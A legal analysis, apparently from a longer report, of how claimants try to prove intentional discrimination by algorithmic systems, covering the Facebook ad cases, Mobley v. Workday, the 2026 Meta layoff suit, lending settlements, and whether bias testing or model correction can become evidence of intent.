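In March 2019 HUD charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act. HUD said Facebook's menus for choosing an audience let advertisers exclude parents, people born outside the United States or users interested in "Hispanic culture", show an advertisement only to men or only to women, and draw a line around neighbourhoods to leave out. It also said Facebook's own delivery software withheld housing advertisements from some groups even when the advertiser wanted to reach everybody.

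HUD had much better evidence of intent for Facebook's ad-targeting menus than for its delivery software. Facebook had offered the menu options and could look up which advertisers had used them. For the delivery software, HUD argued that guessing people's interest in housing from their unrelated habits worked just like an advertiser excluding a group on purpose. That argument compares results and offers little evidence of anyone's reasons.

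Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, so the Justice Department took over from HUD. In June 2022 the department sued for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and filed a settlement the same day. Besides paying the $115,054 penalty, Meta had to drop a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to bring the audience that saw a housing advertisement closer to the eligible audience. By the end of 2023, the two audiences had to differ by no more than 10% in sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements and in estimated race for 81%. The government had alleged intent but accepted a remedy measured by outcomes, so nobody at Meta had to explain in court why the company built the tools.

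Advertisers were easier to accuse of intentional discrimination, because an employer that selects "men" from a menu when placing an advertisement has recorded its own decision to treat the sexes differently. In 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by hiding job advertisements on Facebook from women, older workers or both.

Private claimants also had to show that they had been harmed. In *Opiotennione et al v Facebook Inc complaint* (2019), the plaintiffs accused Facebook of helping financial companies hide advertisements from users based on age and gender, and alleged that it had been "on notice" for at least three years. Proof of notice would have shown knowledge but not purpose. The federal judge never reached the question of intent. She dismissed the case for lack of standing in 2020 because the lead plaintiff had not shown that the practice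 had harmed her personally.

Samantha Liapes did better in the California courts. She was 48 and looking for insurance, and she sued Facebook under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law that usually requires intentional discrimination. The trial judge dismissed her case, but an appeal court revived it in September 2023. The court held that she had adequately alleged intent because Facebook's tools openly used age and gender, both in the options advertisers had to set and in the software that delivered the ads. She did not have to allege ill will towards women or older people. The court also rejected Facebook's defence under section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, because Facebook had designed the tools itself.

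In *Liapes v. Facebook*, the court decided only that the complaint was good enough to proceed, but the decision gives claimants a way to allege intent when a developer feeds the protected trait to a learned model.

Other complaints about delivery software have relied on outcomes. In December 2022, Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022) announced a charge by Real Women in Trucking that combined both kinds of claim. The group alleged that delivery was skewed and that Meta was still letting employers exclude all older workers. In *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, relied on the for-profit college research and alleged, among other theories, that Meta's delivery software was a neutral practice with an adverse effect on Black users. The District of Columbia's civil rights law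 recognises that theory, so the group could win without proving what Meta's engineers intended.

### What happened to the intentional claims against Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday order* (2024) lists his federal claims as intentional discrimination based on race and age, and disparate impact based on race, age and disability.

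Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. According to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*, she noted that his intentional discrimination claims said too little about how he disclosed his protected traits to Workday and about his qualifications for the many jobs he had applied for. These requirements are close to the opening steps of the *McDonnell Douglas* method.

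Mobley filled those gaps, but Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims again on 12 July 2024. He had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its screening tools to discriminate, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that this time she did not allow him to amend the claims.

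The judge let the disparate impact claims continue on much the same facts. The "sheer number" and timing of the rejections, and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. The allegation about training data helps an impact claim by explaining how a gap in outcomes could arise, but it can weaken an intent claim because biased data could produce that gap without anyone wanting it. To show intent, Mobley would have needed some fact about a person at Workday, such as who chose the data and what they said about it.

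Lin also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that the EEOC had supported vendor liability in an April 2024 brief. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from software such as a spreadsheet, which takes no part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer sorts a spreadsheet by age and deletes the older applicants, the employer has supplied both the rule and the intent.

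Everything since then has concerned disparate impact. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can opt into. Mobley supported his request with declarations from four people over 40, who each said they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday's system and failed nearly every time.

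Workday then argued that the federal age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, but dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have taken Workday's view in other cases. An older applicant in Illinois or Georgia would therefore have to prove intent under that statute, and Lin dismissed Mobley's intent claim in 2024.

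In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In November the company asked to break up the collective, which by then had about 15,000 members. If it succeeds, the members would have to pursue their claims individually. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

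### The layoffs at Meta

On 13 July 2026, 26 anonymous current and former Meta employees sued the company in San Francisco over its decision to cut about 8,000 jobs. They alleged that a "constellation" of internal AI systems had helped select them for layoff while they were on medical, parental or disability leave. According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), the systems included an assistant called Metamate, agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity and browsing. The complaint listed 21 causes of action under federal and state law.

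Suppose a productivity score works as alleged, adding up a year's output, and two employees each produce 100 units a week when working. One works all 52 weeks and scores 5,200. The other takes 12 weeks of protected leave and scores 4,000, or 77% of her colleague's total. Pausing the count during her leave or dividing by the weeks she worked would have given them equal scores.

A score like this can break the law in more than one way. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* describes the employees' claim that Meta counted leave as a "negative factor". Federal rules on family and medical leave forbid that, and in the appeals circuit that includes California, workers need not prove the employer's motive. California also has new regulations against automated systems with a disparate impact by disability or sex. But to prove disparate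 treatment, the employees would have to show that someone left the leave weeks in the calculation in order to get rid of disabled workers or people on leave. The complaint alleged that the systems "did not exclude" those people, which is just as consistent with an oversight.

Meta's director of human resources business partner enablement, Linh Doan, declared that managers had made every decision using neutral criteria, including job level, past performance ratings and location, and that no AI had selected anybody. If AI tools had influenced the performance ratings, as the employees alleged, managers could still have relied on skewed scores when making the final decisions, but the employees could not show that this had happened.

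Judge William Orrick refused a temporary restraining order on 17 July. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but not a likelihood of success, since the two sides' declarations conflicted and nobody had tested Meta's. He wrote that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened." Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* reports that Orrick said he had to take Meta at its word because the employees had no evidence to rebut it. He also held that money could later compensate for most of their losses. He was less sure this was true for four employees on visas that Meta sponsored, who had 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that he ordered Meta to explain how it had chosen those four.

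At the 24 August hearing on a longer-lasting injunction, Orrick said the record did not persuade him that the employees were likely to win (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought the claims probably belonged in arbitration, where the employees could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

All 26 had signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitrators and had started those proceedings before Orrick ruled. The employment lawyer Brian Markovitz predicts in *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) that arbitrators will decide everything in confidential agreements with little value as precedent. An arbitrator could therefore find that Meta discriminated on purpose without the next claimant learning of it. Wiessner reports that plaintiffs' lawyers blame arbitration agreements for the small number of public cases over employers'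 use of AI. Workday is an exception because it has no agreements with its customers' applicants.

### Texas, credit and tenant screening

A search on 5 December 2026 turned up no public enforcement action under the Texas act, eleven months after it took effect. It also turned up no lawsuit filed since the CFPB's effects test ended on 21 July that accuses a lender of intentional discrimination through a model.

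Neither result is strong evidence of how often companies discriminate on purpose. A Texas matter can end during the cure period, before it reaches court, and applicants whom a lender refused credit in August may not yet suspect that a model was responsible.

In recent settlements over lending and tenant screening, claimants relied on unequal effects instead of intent. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student-loan company, for $2.5 million. She alleged that its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested for this. In November 2024 a federal judge in Boston approved a $2.275 million settlement with SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. The plaintiffs alleged that its scores ignored the value of housing vouchers and so rated Black and Hispanic voucher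 holders too low.

Both cases relied on disparate impact and ended without a finding of liability. They would have been much weaker as intent claims. A college's default rate is a plausible predictor of repayment, and Earnest's alleged failure to test it would be carelessness at worst. Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. The rule was a deliberate choice about immigration status, but a claimant would still have to connect it to race or national origin.

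Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers can no longer defend against a discrimination claim by saying that they used AI. Plaintiffs trying to prove intent still need evidence of motive, which the law does not provide.

### Where the claims stopped

The cases in which claimants alleged intent, or a mixture of intent and unequal effects, ended as follows:

| Case | How the software used the trait | Outcome | Ruling on intent |
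|---|---|---|---|
| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | Explicit age limits | Settled, 2023 | None |
| Civil rights groups' suits against Facebook | Targeting options | Settled, 2019 | None |
| *United States v. Meta* | Targeting options and learned delivery | Settled on filing, 2022 | None |
| *Opiotennione v. Facebook* | Targeting options and learned delivery | Dismissed for lack of standing, 2020 | None |
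| *Liapes v. Facebook* | Targeting options and learned delivery, both using age and gender | Revived on appeal, 2023 | Adequately alleged |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, intentional claims | Learned screening, no known rule | Dismissed, 2024 | Not adequately alleged |
| *Does v. Meta* | Alleged productivity scores | Restraining order refused, 2026; arbitration under way | None |

Three of the seven claims ended in settlements, which decide neither the law nor what anyone intended. Two were dismissed, but only Mobley's failed for lack of intent. Liapes won the right to continue, and the Meta employees' claims are with arbitrators.

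The explicit rule produced the clearest success, because the EEOC could point to a number in the software. Claimants could also point to targeting options, and those disputes were mainly about whether Facebook or its clients had made the choice and whether the person suing had lost anything. When the model was learned and no rule was known, claimants had to start from rejections or low scores. The intentional discrimination claims against Workday failed before discovery, and the Meta employees lacked the documents that might have answered Doan.

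The seven cases are a small and non-random sample. A company that finds an age limit in its code has good reason to settle quickly, while one with a complicated model is better off seeking dismissal. The outcomes therefore show how hard it is to allege intent against a learned model. They are poor evidence of how a judge or jury would decide a trial in which the claimant had good documents, because no such trial has taken place.

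## Can checking or correcting a model for bias be evidence of intent?

In a trial over intentional discrimination, some of the most revealing documents could be ones that a company produced while trying to be fair. A lender that compares approval rates by group creates a record of what its staff knew. If it then changes the model to narrow the gap, it creates a record of staff acting on a protected trait, which laws against intentional discrimination forbid. A lender that does neither has no such records to disclose.

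### The advantage of not looking

Under *Feeney*, a group B applicant who proves that the lender's staff knew about the 15-point gap still has to prove purpose. In disability cases, American courts have come closest to accepting knowledge alone as proof of intent. Most federal appeals courts award damages for intentional discrimination if a public body knew that it would probably violate a disabled person's rights and failed to act. But disability law requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments, so doing nothing can break the law, whereas the credit statute imposes no duty to close a gap. In *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick* (1979), a school segregation case, the Supreme Court let judges consider that officials kept a policy with full knowledge of its predictable effects, but only as one factor among many.

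The Office of Legal Counsel criticized the EEOC's guidelines for pushing employers to run studies, noting that employers often do not know about a disparity until they run one. Xiang reports that fear of liability already discourages people from measuring or correcting bias in algorithms. Staff who check for bias rarely have demographic data unless the law requires their company to collect it.

The lender's choices leave each group's applicants with different evidence:

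| What the lender does | Evidence for a group B applicant | Evidence for a group A applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Never measures the gap | The outcomes | None |
| Measures it and launches the 15-point model | The outcomes and proof that staff knew | None |
| Measures it and launches a 9-point model instead | Smaller gap, and proof that staff tried to narrow it | A record that staff chose the model because of the groups' results |

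A lender that worried only about intent claims would have little reason to measure its outcomes for bias. Texas offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, but this is a weak incentive because an unequal outcome alone is not a violation there. Lenders that make home loans, or that operate in states such as New Jersey, have a better reason to measure, because they can still be liable for unequal outcomes without proof of intent.

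### What the CFPB told lenders who asked

The CFPB would not confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race or ethnicity to check their own compliance. Industry commenters had also asked it to say that lenders could keep studying how their policies affected different groups, both for business planning and because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability.

The bureau replied that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to tell lenders how to comply with other laws. It did not forbid either kind of analysis. But in the same document it said that disparate-impact liability pressured lenders to do fair-lending analysis, and warned that this pressure encouraged them to balance results by race or sex.

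The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), told clients that the bureau "signals" that such monitoring may continue. That goes further than the bureau's own wording. The firm's advice to keep monitoring is easier to defend for its other reason, that housing law and state laws still cover unequal effects.

### How developers narrow a gap

To narrow a gap deliberately, somebody has to know which applicants or past borrowers belong to which group, at least while building the model.

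**Reweighting the data.** Group B received 5,000 of the lender's 40,000 old loans, or 12.5%, but makes up 20% of its applicants. If the analysts give each group B loan a weight of 1.75 and leave group A's at 1, group B's share of the total weight rises to 20%. Group B's loans then have more influence on how the model learns to recognize reliable borrowers in that group. The analysts use the trait to set the weights, but the finished model never receives it as an input.

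**Adding a constraint to the training.** Instead of minimising only the average error, the analysts can have the computer minimise

average error + *λ* × (gap between the groups' approval rates)²

where *λ* is a number they choose. At zero, training ignores the gap, and as they raise *λ*, the computer accepts more error to make the gap smaller. It needs to know each past borrower's group during training but not each new applicant's. However, a model with enough inputs can work out much of that for itself. It might add points for attending the school where 75% of the applicants come from group B. A group A applicant from that school would benefit, and a group B applicant from another school would not.

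**Choosing among models.** The trait appears only when the analysts compare the candidates' approval rates and pick one with a narrower gap.

The lender keeps its model but sets separate cut-offs, refusing group A applicants whose estimated risk is above 10% and group B applicants whose estimated risk is above 12%. Someone with an 11% risk gets the loan only if she is in group B. When it decides each application, the lender has to know the applicant's group or estimate it from her name and address.

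**Using the trait as an input.** The same fact can mean different things in different groups. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters based on a written exam and a field test. If the written exam predicts success well only for white candidates and the field test only for the others, the city might count the exam for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of anyone else's. Bent says this would be illegal, because since 1991 Title VII has banned adjusting scores or cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. It is unsettled whether a model that learned similar weights would count as a "test."

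### The firefighters' exam in *Ricci*

New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for its firefighters in 2003. Nineteen candidates, 17 white and two Hispanic, scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared that Black firefighters would sue over the disparity, so it discarded the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city and won 5–4 in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

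The Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment because it threw out the results on account of the race of the people who had done well. Wanting to avoid discriminating against others did not by itself excuse this. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact, and it did not have one.

That defence is of little use to the invented lender. If neither the credit statute nor the Texas chapter makes unequal results unlawful, the lender cannot have strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over them. Removing disparate-impact liability therefore also removes the main justification that *Ricci* recognised for correcting a disparity.

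How far *Ricci* applies to models depends on what New Haven did wrong. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) points to the Court's concern for candidates who had spent time and money preparing for an exam that the city had promised to use. The majority also said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. On this reading, the lender may compare candidate models' results by group before launch. Its actions would be much closer to New Haven's if it scored a month's applications, looked at who had been approved, and then scored all the applications again with another model.

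### A neutral rule adopted for its racial effect

*Ricci* left open whether a rule that never mentions race and applies only to future applicants can be intentional discrimination because of the motive for adopting it. That question arose in a dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the Fairfax County School Board replaced the school's entrance exam with a policy that guaranteed places to the strongest applicants from every middle school. Evaluators were not told applicants' race. According to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*, Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from between 65% and 75% to 54.36% under the new policy. They made up slightly less than half of the applicants under that policy.

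A group of parents and students sued. Their lawyers argued, in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Coalition for TJ Cert Petition* (2023), that the board had changed the rules to racially balance the class by excluding Asian Americans. Virginia and 20 other states (2023) supported the challengers, citing the board's dissatisfaction with the school's racial composition. The trial judge agreed with the challengers, but the Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed his decision in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). By two votes to one, the judges found neither a disparate impact on Asian Americans nor an intent to discriminate against them.

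The two sides measured the impact differently, and the difference matters for lenders. Asian Americans still did better than their share of applicants would predict, but worse than under the old policy. If the lender switches to a 9-point model and still makes 5,700 loans, it will approve 4,704 people in group A (58.8%) and 996 in group B (49.8%). Group A will still have a higher approval rate than group B, but 96 fewer approvals than with the 15-point model.

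The Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* in 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented from that order and thought the comparison with the old policy was the right one. He called the Fourth Circuit's understanding of intent "patently incorrect and dangerous" and objected that it would let officials discriminate against any group that went on outperforming others. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Fourth Circuit's decision still binds judges in its region.

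The Office of Legal Counsel cited Alito's dissent in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII and wrote that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It identified the victims as the people who are "balanced down". The Justice Department had taken a similar position in its July 2025 guidance on proxies.

The lawyers also wrote in the same opinion that refusing an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects can support a strong inference of discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer with two equally good models gives group B evidence of intent if it keeps the 15-point model, and discriminates against group A if it adopts the 9-point model to narrow the gap. It could avoid both problems by choosing the 9-point model for another reason, such as its simplicity. But an employer that has already seen both gaps will struggle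 to prove that they played no part.

The lawyers' view also stretches the purpose test in *Feeney*. A manager who wants more approvals in group B may regret every refusal in group A. But if the number of loans is fixed, each additional approval in one group requires a refusal in the other, and a court could decide that wanting one means wanting the other. Commenters told the CFPB that lending need not involve this trade-off. If the lender relaxed the 9-point model's cut-off slightly, it could approve 1,020 people in group B and still approve 4,800 in group A, as before. The 120 additional loans would be among its riskiest.

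### Kim's case for race-aware design

Kim argues that a court should ask whether a correction discriminates against anybody before asking whether it is justified, a step that scholars and lawyers often skip. In her view, the law restricts sorting individuals by race but not being aware of race while designing a process.

She relies on several decisions and opinions. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man sued after losing a job to a woman. The employer had advertised the job nationally to attract a diverse pool, and the appeals court held that having to compete against more qualified people was not a harm the law recognises. In a 2007 case on school integration, Justice Kennedy wrote that officials could consider racial demographics when choosing sites for new schools, and would probably not have to meet the strictest constitutional test. Even Justice Scalia, who firmly opposed racial preferences, accepted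 in 1989 that a state could favour small or new businesses to undo the effects of past discrimination, although the benefits might differ by race.

Kim's analysis separates the correction methods more finely than the June 2026 opinion does. The last column applies the government lawyers' reasoning to each of them, as if the trait were race:

| Correction | When the developer uses the trait | Kim's view | The June 2026 reasoning |
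|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the loans deleted from two branches | To notice the problem | Lawful | Depends on the reason |
| Weighting group B's loans at 1.75 | During training | Lawful | Unlawful if meant to change the balance |
| Choosing the 9-point model | When comparing models | Uncertain, but safer with a reason beyond the numbers | Unlawful if meant to change the balance |
| Constraining the gap | During training | Uncertain | Unlawful |
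| Separate cut-offs to equalise approvals | At each decision | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| The trait as one input among many | At each decision | Sometimes lawful | Unlawful |

Kim does not think keeping the trait out of the finished model is a complete defence either. She says that a developer who used racial data in training to find close proxies, and then used those proxies to exclude a group, would undoubtedly be discriminating. Her distinction therefore depends partly on the developer's purpose, and her opponents dispute that intending to help one group is different from intending to harm another.

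Credit law is also stricter than the law Kim mainly discusses. Regulation B generally bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. This seems to rule out separate cut-offs and the use of those traits as inputs. A group A applicant would argue that the ban covers the weights too, since they openly depend on group membership. The lender could answer that it weighted past loans and applied one formula to every new applicant.

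Kim wrote before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023 and before *Callais*. Banks and colleagues want companies to be able to correct their models, but they think the Court may be moving against this. They warn that retraining on reweighted data, or accepting a less accurate model to narrow a racial gap, could count as discrimination under the reasoning in *Ricci*. Kim's argument is still the better account of *Ricci*, because the majority approved of considering race while designing a test, but it is a less reliable prediction of what the present Court would do.

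### Affirmative action as a fallback

If a correction does count as discrimination, Bent thinks an employer's most promising justification is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Kaiser Aluminum had reserved half the places in a plant's training programme for Black workers, who made up 39% of the local workforce but held 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft jobs. The Supreme Court allowed this because the plan was temporary, addressed an obvious imbalance in jobs that had long been segregated, and did not cause white workers to lose their jobs. An employer that limits the gap between groups in its model's results would have to meet similar conditions. The Office of Legal Counsel doubts that *Weber* is still sound. The case also concerned employment, so it would not directly protect a lender.

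In credit law, Congress made an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders could reserve one for a racial group until 21 July 2026, when the CFPB barred them from defining these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), looked for a justification that government agencies could use. They expected courts to treat most methods of correcting algorithms as affirmative action, and suggested that an agency measure how much its own past discrimination contributed to a disparity and correct only that much. Kim replies that past intent is very hard to prove and that few agencies will collect evidence against themselves. The invented lender would face the same problem. It could defend itself against group A's lawsuit by showing that its managers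 once demanded extra documents from group B, but group B could then use that evidence in its own lawsuit.

### Who has the better evidence against the lender?

Suppose the manager chooses the 9-point model, which is as accurate as the 15-point one, and writes: "Same accuracy. Picked this one because it approves about 100 more people in group B." That memo gives a refused applicant in group A an explicit statement that the groups' results decided the choice. When a manager added time at the current address to hold down group B's approvals, a group B applicant had only the Monday report, the Wednesday request and whatever a court would infer. People tend to write down their reasons when they think they are correcting an injustice, but usually not when they want to exclude a group. Under *Ames*, both applicants face the same standard of proof.

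She therefore has better evidence of what the manager wanted, but it is less clear that the aim was unlawful. Nobody disputes that a lender may not add an input to keep group B out. Kim and the Justice Department disagree about whether a lender may prefer the less unequal of two equally accurate models, and Kim found no case directly on the point.

The group A applicant also has to show that the choice affected her. Kim argues that this is harder than it seems, because equally good models refuse different people and none of them is the correct baseline. Suppose switching from the 15-point model to the 9-point one turns 310 group A approvals into refusals and 214 group A refusals into approvals. Some of those changes would have happened even if the analysts had only retrained the 15-point model. But this lender kept both finalists, so if it would otherwise have launched the 15-point model,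 the 310 people can identify the model that would have approved them. Kim's argument is stronger for a developer that considered fairness from the start and never had a rejected finalist to compare.

The lender's strongest answer may be that it was undoing earlier discrimination. Without the address input and the deletion of the two branches' loans, its original model would have approved about 1,010 people in group B. The 9-point model approves 996, so the lender can say that it has restored most of the approvals group B lost through those choices and given the group no advantage. Even the government lawyers accept remedies for specific, proven discrimination. But the lender would have to admit that the manager meant to exclude group B, and the memo would have to give that as the reason.

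A memo about the cause of the gap would be easier to defend than one about its size. For example, "We removed time at the current address because nobody could justify asking for it" describes a flaw in the model, while "we needed to get below 10 points" describes a target. A manager who wanted to exclude group B could write an equally respectable memo, so in either case a court should ask whether anyone checked the stated reason before choosing the model.
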